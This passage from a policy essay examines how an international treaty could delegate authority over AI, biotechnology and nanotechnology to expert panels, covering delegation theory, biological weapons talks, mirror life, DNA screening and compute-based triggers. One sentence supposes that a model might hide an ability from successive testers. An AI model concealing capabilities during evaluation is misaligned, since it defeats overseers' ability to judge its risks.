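The parties cannot take every decision themselves because some must be made too quickly, but they still have to decide how much to trust the people who decide for them. Political scientists study this as a relationship between a principal (here, the parties), who hands over a task, and an agent (the body of experts), who carries it out. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) quote a 2006 definition of delegation by Darren Hawkins and three colleagues as "a conditional grant of authority" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. The grant is conditional because the principal can withdraw it. Bradley and Kelley do not require grants to be conditional, since some are much harder to withdraw than others, and they count the difficulty of withdrawal as one measure of how much states have given up.

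One classification lists eight types of power that states can grant to an international body. Research and advice power lets the body study a risk and recommend what to do. Monitoring and enforcement power includes inspections and penalties, and adjudication power lets the body decide disputes. With agenda-setting power, it chooses what the parties vote on. Policy implementation power lets it spend money and run programmes, and redelegation power lets it pass work on, for example by hiring an outside laboratory to test a model. Regulatory power lets it make rules that fill gaps in the treaty, while legislative power lets it change the treaty itself and issue directives that bind states.

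Bradley and Kelley classify changes to annexes as regulatory, not legislative. The difference matters because some national constitutions require parliament to vote on new treaty obligations. But they admit that regulation can go far enough to amount to legislation. If the experts lowered a FLOP limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁰, they would change only a number in a schedule, but they would outlaw the work of many university departments. This is another reason to let the parties set the range and the experts set the number within it.

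How much states give up also depends on whether the body's decisions are binding and on how independent it is. A vague mandate, secure funding and a treaty that is hard to leave all make a body more independent. Bradley and Kelley think states give up the most when they delegate matters of national security or matters they have traditionally regulated at home. AI and biotechnology fall into both categories. Some states also give up more than others under the same rules. In Bradley and Kelley's example, the Dominican Republic and Iran accept the same limits on nuclear weapons from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but only Iran gives up anything it might have wanted. Similarly, a FLOP limit would greatly constrain the United States and China, but would barely affect a country without large data centres.

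States that hand over decisions gain expertise and no longer have to renegotiate every detail. They can also make more believable promises, because independent experts are less tempted than a government is to go easy on its own companies. This is also the usual argument for independent central banks.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European Union (EU) regulators, saw that this argument makes the right kind of agent depend on why a government delegates. A government that delegates to get expertise wants an agent who shares its aims and whom it can correct, but one that delegates to make a promise credible needs an agent who will refuse to go along if the government changes its mind. A drafter therefore needs to know why the states are handing over each decision. It is safe for them to closely supervise the experts who update a list of DNA sequences, but an American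 or Chinese veto over stop orders would remove most of the credibility that the experts were supposed to provide.

Governments may also find that they cannot control experts who are good at their job. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Competence versus control* that this is only partly because an agent knows things the principal does not. Competent agents also have power, because the principal needs the benefits they provide and fears the trouble they could cause. If the treaty body employed most of the people able to tell whether an AI model was safe, governments could read every document it produced and still be unable to overrule it with confidence. They could keep the body weak, but then it would do its work badly. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, describes the same dilemma in the many agencies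 that help EU governments regulate their common market. Governments can probably ease it only by employing some experts of their own, which small states can hardly afford.

### When biased experts are better than none

A simple model, standard in economics and political science, compares the loss from ignorance with the loss from bias. Suppose the parties have to decide how many steps to tighten a safety limit. The right number, θ, depends on facts they do not know. Their best guess is zero, which means leaving the limit alone, but the right number varies around that guess with variance σ². The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so an error of two steps produces a loss of 4 and an error of three steps a loss of 9.

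If the parties keep the decision, they leave the limit unchanged and their average loss is σ². If they delegate it, the experts learn θ but choose θ + b, because they are more cautious than the governments, and the parties' loss is always b². (A negative b would describe experts who are less cautious, perhaps because they used to work in the industry.) The parties should delegate if b² is smaller than σ². With b = 2 and σ² = 9, for example, the average loss is 4 if they delegate and 9 if they don't, so delegating is better even though the experts always go two steps further than the parties would like.

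They can do better still by capping the experts' discretion. Suppose all values of θ between −5.2 and +5.2 are equally likely, which gives a variance of 9. The best cap is then 3.2 steps, the top of the range minus b. It limits the experts whenever θ is above 1.2. In those cases θ averages 3.2, so the cap is right on average. The experts' decisions are then wrong by zero to two steps in either direction, instead of always by two, and the average squared error falls from 4 to 1.3. Over all cases, it falls from 4 to about 3.

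A cap also lets the parties use experts they would not otherwise trust. When b = 4, the loss is 16 if the experts have free discretion, 9 if the parties keep the decision, and 7.8 if they delegate with the best cap, 1.2 steps.

The three questions for sorting decisions fit into this model. A decision is technical when experts can remove much of the variance. They rarely remove all of it, and the rest adds to the loss from delegating. If they could remove only half of a variance of 9, the loss from delegating would be 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, hardly less than the loss of 9 from keeping the decision. When a decision depends on values, b may be large and expertise removes little of the variance.

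When a decision goes out of date quickly, the variance grows fast after each vote. If it grew steadily from zero to 9 over a year, it would pass 4 after a little over five months. Until then, the parties' last decision would on average be more accurate than a new decision by biased experts. Parties that can vote every few months therefore have less reason to delegate than those that meet once a year.

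The model is a poor guide to irreversible harm because in the model a limit two steps too strict is exactly as bad as one two steps too lax. Governments can relax a strict limit the next year, but they cannot undo a pandemic that a lax limit failed to prevent.

The cap can also be dangerous. The calculation assumed that θ is never above 5.2. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the right answer is 20 steps. In that case, experts who had to stop at 3.2 would fall 16.8 steps short. This possibility would raise the average loss from capped delegation from about 3 to 5.8, more than the 4 for experts with no cap. These figures probably understate the problem, since it is hard to say how many delayed products would be as bad as human extinction.

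For such risks, it may be better to limit a strict order's duration, as with emergency orders, than its severity. The experts' power to relax a rule needs a tighter limit, because the harm from a mistake may be permanent. But a strict order may also do permanent harm, for example by stopping a vaccine factory during an epidemic. For an event that has never happened, the experts' estimate may be little better than the governments' guess.

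The model also has only one principal. A real treaty has several, and they would disagree about b from the start, because a government whose companies lead in AI would lose more from a cautious panel than its neighbours would. If the purpose of delegating is to make a promise credible, b is also partly a benefit, because governments want experts who will refuse them later.

### How much power states really delegate

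According to the theory, states have good reasons to delegate, but Guzman and Landsidle argue that they seldom do. They wrote in 2008 to reassure Americans who feared that international organisations were taking over their government. They examined the cases that worried people most and found that "what delegation exists tends to be highly constrained" or highly technical.

Guzman and Landsidle's evidence is discouraging for anyone who hopes to give experts day-to-day powers. When they wrote, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had never sped up a phase-out without consensus, and no member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had tried to use its voting rules. They doubted that states had given up anything important where they could opt out of a change to an annex by objecting to it. They accepted the EU and the UN Security Council as real exceptions, but attributed them to special circumstances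 after the Second World War that have not recurred.

Guzman and Landsidle conceded that states have made some smaller delegations. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, a majority of the agency's board can change the lists of equipment and materials that states must report, and no state has to ratify the change. They thought a national security exception made this delegation less serious than it looks, but they called it real and desirable, because requiring consensus would work badly against nuclear cheating. This is probably the closest precedent for putting lists of chips or DNA sequences in an annex. However, the power belongs to a board of governments, which has to consult experts but not follow their advice.

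Guzman and Landsidle also found that states delegate more to courts than to rule-makers. The WTO's Appellate Body, a panel of seven that hears trade disputes, had issued 87 reports in thirteen years, and its rulings were binding in practice. Guzman and Landsidle expected political pressure to keep the panel within bounds, but it ended up disabling the panel. The United States, which accused the panel of overreaching, blocked new appointments until, by December 2019, too few panelists were left to hear an appeal. WTO members had delegated enough power for a large state to resent, but a single member could still take it back.

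The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *When, What, and Why Do States Choose to Delegate?* (2008), sampled agreements from the UN's treaty collection and found that almost half delegate something. States turn to outside bodies more often when they expect problems with enforcement, when the future is uncertain, and when the parties are numerous and different from one another. All of these conditions would apply to a treaty on AI. But states most often delegate the settling of disputes, and Guzman and Landsidle noted that none of the nearly one hundred agreements in the sample lets an outside body make rules beyond those in the agreement.

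*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed measurements. It scores 76 international organisations from zero to one on delegation and on pooling (making decisions by votes in which a single state can be outvoted). The delegation score depends on how far people who do not take instructions from governments set the agenda, make the final decisions and settle disputes. Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Between 1950 and 2010, the delegation score changed for 49 organisations and rose for 44 of them.

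This shows that delegation has grown, but it does not contradict Guzman and Landsidle's main point. The averages are still low, and the authors compare the whole rise in delegation since 1975 to replacing occasional arbitration with a standing court. The scores also rest mainly on formal rules, so an organisation whose rules allow voting gets a higher score even if it never votes. The data end in 2010, before the Appellate Body collapsed.

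Independent bodies have the most influence over budgets and everyday policy, and the least over who may join, who should be suspended and how to rewrite the founding treaty. Governments have thus arrived at something like the four tiers without a theory to guide them. However, independent staff often set the agenda and prepare everyday decisions but very rarely make the final decision. One exception is the World Meteorological Organization, whose Executive Council consists largely of the heads of national weather services.

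States can also speed up decisions without delegating them, by pooling authority among themselves. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) examined 72 organisations and found practically no correlation between delegation and pooling (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, ranks near the top for pooling, but its staff of about 300 mostly support committees of governments. As its membership grew, waiting for two thirds of members to ratify each change became too slow, so the organisation adopted tacit acceptance instead of giving its staff more power. A drafter who wants to give final decisions to experts should be able to explain why tacit acceptance would not be enough. It might be enough for the yearly revision of a FLOP limit, but not for a training run that goes wrong and needs an immediate response.

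Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with many members tend to have more delegation and more pooling. Those that deal with many subjects have more delegation but less pooling, apparently because governments do not want to lose a vote on a matter that might cause trouble at home. Such governments might accept expert staff but still insist on a veto, much as the United States and China would under the 2025 draft.

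Hooghe and colleagues found only two organisations in which the permanent staff made final decisions in any of the areas they studied. One is the Commonwealth, whose secretariat has made the final decisions since 2004 about members that fall behind with their payments. The other is the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority settled the budget and some policy from 1952 to 1967. Its six members included France and West Germany, and coal and steel had been essential to the war they had just fought. Governments that distrust each other have therefore put a strategic industry under independent officials at least once. But West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed the treaty, and none of the six was trying to get ahead of the others in a technology that might decide the next war.

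## One body for AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, or several

The drafters of a treaty on dangerous technologies can choose one body for all the technologies or a separate body for each. Wilson wanted a single body from the start, whereas the 2025 draft deals only with AI. The six member states of the Coal and Steel Community faced the same choice when they wanted common rules for atomic energy and for trade in general. In 1958 they set up two more communities, each with its own commission, without changing the mandate of the High Authority, which regulated coal and steel. Nine years later they merged the three bodies into one.

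### Where the technologies meet

Wilson expected the three technologies to overlap so much that a treaty covering all of them would be "best equipped to regulate their use". One example was a weapon in which a nanoparticle releases a lethal engineered organism when it detects certain genes in a person. Another was an AI that invents new technologies in the other two fields. Nobody is known to have built the weapon, but AI has begun to design organisms.

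In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Still, the chairman of the biological weapons talks in Geneva told delegates in August 2026 that AI-designed viruses were "creating new security challenges", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

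The overlap also affects the reporting thresholds a regulator would choose. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. An AI regulator with no biologists might have set the same threshold for both kinds of model.

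Wilson's other main argument was that scientists will probably discover dangers nobody has thought of yet, and that a general treaty could cover them without a new negotiation. A single convention would also give the public one place to debate which risks to accept.

Wilson also argued that the rules must bind every country, because dangerous work would otherwise move to wherever it is legal. When the United States considered a ban on human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to clone people in Mexico or Japan. This is a good reason for every state to join, but it applies equally to a single treaty and to three separate ones.

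Convergence is a better reason for regulators to cooperate than to merge. Most of the decisions in the 2025 draft, such as whether an owner may move its chips, have nothing to do with biology, and a biologist checking the air filters of a vaccine laboratory rarely needs an AI researcher. The US government has kept the two fields apart. Its July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research leaves AI-assisted biology eligible for funding and sets up an interagency group to monitor it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Even *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on the merging of biology with AI (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations for general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening.

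### How the technologies differ

| | AI | Biotechnology | Advanced nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Data centres, chip sales, electricity use | DNA orders and some high-security laboratories; otherwise ordinary equipment | Nobody knows yet |
| Who does the work | For the largest models, a few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Thousands of universities, companies and state laboratories | A small number of research groups |
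| How quickly harm could spread | Minutes to days, over networks | Days to months, from person to person | Unknown; it depends on whether the machines could copy themselves |
| Treaty that already applies | None on catastrophic risk | Biological Weapons Convention; Cartagena Protocol for trade in modified organisms | None |

The differences between these fields would affect almost everything the experts do. An AI panel would deal repeatedly with the same few companies and could learn a lot from their electricity use. A biology panel would have to rely on thousands of laboratories to follow rules that inspectors could rarely check. The two panels would also need different staff. If a single board had fifteen members, five from each field, ten would vote on each permit without special knowledge of the subject, which would remove much of the reason for delegating to experts.

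A single treaty also gives a government more reasons to refuse it. The United States belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention but not to the Convention on Biological Diversity or its Cartagena Protocol, so it accepts some international rules on biology and rejects others. If one treaty covered all three technologies, an objection to its rules on laboratories could keep out the country with the most advanced AI. Hooghe and Marks also found that governments are less willing to accept majority votes in organisations that deal with many subjects.

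Existing treaties could handle some of the work, though Wilson thought them a poor basis for it. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires its parties to control the risks of modified organisms but does not specify how. The Cartagena Protocol mostly covers organisms that cross borders, and each country decides how much risk is acceptable. If a modified virus escapes, the protocol requires the government to notify other countries that might be affected, but by then it may be too late.

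### Twenty-five years of talks on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most obvious home for a biology panel. It has 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. They may not make or keep pathogens in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This ban doesn't cover most accidents, because a laboratory that makes a deadly virus to develop a vaccine complies with the convention even if its air filters are bad.

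In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would give the convention the inspectors it lacks. By 2001 they had a draft of about two hundred pages. It required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, and it created an organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the protocol that year, arguing that it would not catch cheats, would harm research on defences against biological weapons and would raise costs for the biotechnology industry. The talks collapsed, and the Obama administration did not revive them. It thought that a state could easily disguise a weapons programme as legitimate research, and that such research was becoming harder to monitor.

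Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including scientific developments, compliance and international cooperation, and decides by consensus. It could not adopt its final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded. By the end of August 2026 the parties had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, but no part is final until they accept the whole. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks.

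The remaining few per cent include some of the oldest disputes. The parties still disagree about whether verification could be legally binding, which the United States raised questions about in August. On exports, some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the text in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

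The working group's last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group then reports to a review conference in 2027. The chairman wants that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.

The plan for scientific advice is among the most advanced parts of the text. Every party could take part in a large review group, and a smaller committee of experts, serving as individuals, would write the reports. The group would report to the parties every year and compile its findings for each review conference. Speakers at a side event in August agreed that such a mechanism should be "strictly advisory", according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The draft report would also set up another working group to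 continue discussing compliance. Even complete success in December would therefore give the convention only a panel of advisers and more talks about inspection, and nobody would gain the authority to close a laboratory.

Much of the trouble in Geneva comes from linking subjects, which weakens the case for starting again with a single new body. The science mechanism is paired with one for international cooperation, and negotiators have rearranged paragraphs so that the two match. If the same treaty also covered AI, a quarrel over chip exports could hold up a decision about viruses. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would do better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no cooperation clause to balance against the ban.

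Linking issues in a negotiation can also help countries agree. A country with no large data centres might accept limits on AI in return for help with its vaccine laboratories. In the talks on biological weapons, though, linking issues seems to have produced more delay than agreement.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

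No laboratory has made a mirror bacterium. It might become possible in ten to thirty years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists warned of the danger, and a German government committee on biological safety later supported their main findings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that several researchers who once hoped to create mirror bacteria now think nobody should. A ban on mirror bacteria would have to allow single mirror molecules, which could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

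In July 2026 the US government ended federal funding for work that creates mirror organisms, according to Clemson University (2026). This does not stop privately funded laboratories from trying to create them. By September no government had banned such research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy. There are signs that the United States and China could agree. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have jointly called for national and international rules.

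No international body is clearly responsible for mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover it if it were developed as a weapon, but a curious scientist is more likely to create it. The Cartagena Protocol would apply mainly if the organism crossed a border, and the United States is not a party to it.

A new biology panel could also miss mirror life if its rules were lists of pathogens and DNA sequences. Scientists write mirror DNA with the same four letters as ordinary DNA, so the written sequence for a mirror copy of a harmless bacterium's genome would look harmless. Synthetic cells, which researchers assemble from molecules, cause a similar problem. They range from mixtures that cannot reproduce to cells with a full genome, and Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on sequences and organisms does not fit them well. Drafters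 could avoid some of these gaps by basing the treaty's scope on what a thing can do, for example whether it can reproduce outside a laboratory and whether immune systems can recognise it.

### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can order it from a company that makes it chemically. Many companies first compare the order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, but no treaty requires them to. A customer refused by one company can try another with laxer checks, or buy a machine and make the DNA at home. Wilson found such machines for sale on eBay in 2012.

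IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, offers free screening software and a map of the rules that already covers more than fifty regulatory frameworks, according to UNIDIR. A common list would be simpler for the companies and leave fewer gaps for a dangerous customer to exploit. This is probably the easiest operational task to give to an international panel, because the companies are few compared with their customers and a check takes little time.

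AI makes it less clear which panel should have the task. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, aiming to change their sequences but keep their shape. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful. The experiment still shows that whoever maintains the list of sequences needs to know what the latest design tools can do.

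### Is there still a case for including nanotechnology?

In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006), the law professors Kenneth Abbott, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester considered a treaty in which states would first agree only on principles, regular meetings and the exchange of information. States would add binding rules in later protocols once they understood the risks. The model was the ozone regime, in which a 1985 convention with few firm duties led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. No negotiations on a nanotechnology treaty followed, and by 2013 Marchant and Abbott were recommending non-binding standards instead.

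Governments have regulated nanotechnology mostly as a branch of chemistry. Since 2020 the EU has required companies to provide specific safety data on chemicals in the form of very small particles, and it requires labels on cosmetics that contain them. In 2017 the United States introduced a one-time reporting rule for manufacturers of such particles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, develops common methods for testing the particles. These rules deal with questions such as whether a particle damages the lungs, and none was written for a machine that assembles weapons atom by atom.

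Experts once considered nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as AI. At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants how likely various technologies were to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for both nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI. The respondents were a small group who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so their answers are weak evidence of the real risk, but they do show what worried people in the field. The philosopher Toby Ord's list of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) had separate entries for AI and engineered pandemics but none for nanotechnology.

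Known physics does not rule out the machines. *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate they might become. AI could also speed up their design. The present evidence justifies asking governments to report any serious progress, and perhaps having a small group of scientists meet once a year. A full regulatory panel would have nothing to do. It might start regulating products such as sunscreens and paints, which would make the treaty unpopular without making anyone safer from a catastrophe.

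### One treaty, several panels

A framework treaty is a middle option between one body and several. The main text would set up a conference of the parties, a secretariat and common rules on appointments, budgets and overrides. Each technology would have its own protocol and panel of experts. A state could join the AI protocol but not the one on biology, and only the parties to a protocol would vote on it.

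Each protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, deals with one type of weapon, and a state has to accept at least two protocols when it joins. If a new treaty had separate protocols for AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, a similar minimum could stop governments from joining only the nanotechnology protocol, which would place no burden on them.

Each protocol also needs to start independently of the others, because an AI protocol that had to wait for the one on biology could be delayed for decades. The World Health Organization, for example, adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but states cannot sign it until an annex with the rules for sharing pathogens is ready. They were still negotiating the annex in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

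Separate panels will sometimes disagree. Suppose a company wants to train a model that designs viruses for gene therapy. The AI panel can judge the computers and the training method, but the biology panel knows better what the finished model might be used for. The treaty could require both panels to approve such a model, which is safe but slow, or name one to decide after consulting the other. It seems sensible to give the biology panel the last word wherever the danger comes from an organism. A joint committee could decide which cases involve both panels, preferably within a few days.

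### Adding a fourth technology

Even when a treaty can cover new subjects, its parties may be slow to add them. The parties to the conventional weapons treaty banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them. But they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and still had no protocol on them in October 2026, when Peru's ambassador proposed negotiating one and finishing a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can delay a new protocol for years.

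The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals has a better procedure. Any party can nominate a chemical. A committee of 31 specialists, appointed by governments, checks the chemical against written criteria, assesses its harm and examines possible controls. The conference of the parties then decides whether to list it, and a state that disagrees with a listing can opt out. The convention began with twelve chemicals and now covers more than thirty. Switzerland nominated UV-328, an additive that protects plastic from sunlight, in 2020, and the parties listed it in 2023.

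Adding a new technology to a treaty is a bigger step than adding a new chemical, because it may bring a whole industry under control. Wilson proposed letting a majority or two thirds of the parties make that decision for all of them. This is fast, but few governments would ratify a treaty that others could later extend to their most profitable companies.

A drafter could divide the step in two. First, two thirds of the parties could vote to put a technology on a watch list. Every party would then have to report on its work in the field, and a temporary panel would study the risks and draft a protocol. The second step would be the protocol, which would bind the states that ratify it. Permits, bans and inspections would come only at this stage. Nanotechnology could start on the watch list, and so could mirror life if the biology protocol did not already cover it.

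States that refused to ratify would be free to continue, and they might be the ones doing the most dangerous work. The others could make that work harder by refusing to sell them equipment or fund their research. The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, which gave many governments a practical reason to join. The same method would work for mirror life only if the materials needed to build it were hard for a country to produce itself.

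## Writing the conditions under which the body may act

Once governments have chosen the technologies, they have to write down the trigger, which is the condition that must be met before the experts can intervene. It has to be loose enough for the experts to act before an accident, but strict enough that they can't close a laboratory just because they dislike it.

### Three forms of precaution

Treaties on uncertain dangers usually contain some version of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain about it. Wilson cites a count of at least twenty definitions, which vary widely in how much they require.

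The 1992 climate convention has a weak version of the precautionary principle, which says that parties "should" not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing action. A government that does nothing can still comply, as long as it gives some other reason, such as cost.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health treats precaution as an exception. A member may restrict imports temporarily when the evidence is insufficient, but it must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Each country chooses its own level of protection. That works for beef but not for an engineered virus, which could escape in the most lenient country and spread to the strictest.

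The rules on trade in endangered species go further by requiring the parties to decide in the interest of conserving a species when they are unsure how it is doing. Wilson wants a similar binding duty for dangerous technologies, with roughly the same standards everywhere.

Governments would be unlikely to accept a duty to regulate every speculative risk, so Wilson adds a threshold from a European Commission paper of 2000. The duty begins when available data give "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeds the acceptable level. One of Wilson's examples is a swarm of tiny robots that searches for oil underground. If the experts found reasonable grounds for concern, states would have to regulate the robots or ban them until researchers knew more, and the developer would then have to rebut the concern.

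The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong duty of precaution forbids inaction as well as action. If a government bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, utilities may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the same duty would also forbid the ban. Sunstein thinks people find precaution helpful only because they look at one danger and overlook the others.

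In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Wilson applies it, states would have to take such precautions only if they cost little and do not draw money from other crucial investments. One example is a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

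The narrower principle is more useful, but it doesn't settle cases where acting and not acting could each lead to catastrophe, for instance if the AI model that might escape is also the best tool for stopping an engineered pandemic. It also needs a plausibility test, or anyone could trigger it by imagining a catastrophe.

The limit on cost is probably the best part, because it suggests that the evidence the experts need should depend on the measure they want to take. If a catastrophe would do L dollars of damage, a measure that costs C dollars is worth taking when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than C/L. If L is $10 trillion, a $1 million test has to lower the probability by more than one in ten million, and a $1 billion pause by more than one in ten thousand. The treaty could therefore let the experts demand a test on a vague suspicion but require much better evidence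 for a stop order.

### Who has to prove what

Wilson would require developers to prove that a product is safe enough, as most countries do for new medicines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that differ on whether to do the same for AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The researcher Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical public. Because an AI that answers biology questions well may still be harmless, one such test is a randomised trial of whether people without training can make a biological weapon with an AI's help.

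The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual with a new technology. If the experts must prove danger, they may have to wait for an accident, but if the developer must prove safety, the experts can stop almost anything, because it is very hard to prove that failures are rare. A run of n trials without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that its risk of an escape is below one in a million per year, a laboratory would need about three million years of operation without one.

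In practice the body would have to use indirect evidence to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred years would all fail in the same year about once in a million years. But a power cut might disable all three, so the experts would spend much of their time checking whether the barriers are independent. The treaty should specify what kinds of evidence count. Otherwise a cautious panel could reject every application without announcing a ban.

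### What a trigger can measure

Computation is the easiest thing to measure, and the 2025 draft uses it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They describe these thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ in this way.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had failed to cover an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported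 a Californian safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computers, because small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Another user replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more compute. The disclosure discredits 10²⁶ FLOP as the only trigger, but it weakens the 2025 draft less, because that draft bans training above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would still need about twenty years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That margin will shrink because a compute limit loosens every year.

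Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly. However, they come after at least some of the training, and a small change in the wording of a question can alter the result. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

Incidents are the most convincing evidence, and for biology they may be the most practical trigger, since an unusual infection in a laboratory worker is hard to dispute. But the first serious incident may itself be the catastrophe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious people. Finke also warns that someone who wants to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents on purpose.

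The experts could also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. People want to know this probability, but no inspector can check the estimate. If a pause is worthwhile when the probability is above one in ten thousand, and the panel members' estimates range from one in a thousand to one in a million, they will vote according to temperament. Such estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate first.

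Every measure fails in its own way, so a drafter has to decide how to combine them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each of two tests catches 70% of the dangerous models but flags 10% of the safe ones. If the tests fail independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Safe models flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 7 | 99 |
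| Either test is enough | 9.1 | 188 |
| Both tests must agree | 4.9 | 10 |

The "either" rule suits a mild measure, such as a closer inspection. The panel would soon lose support if it stopped 188 harmless models to catch nine dangerous ones, so a stop order needs a second step to tell the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Real tests are also less independent than these, because a model that hides an ability from one tester may hide it from the next.

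### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another yardstick, based on perplexity. AI companies first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −ln p, and the average loss is the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.90 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 41% on (geometric) average, and 0.70 means about 50%.

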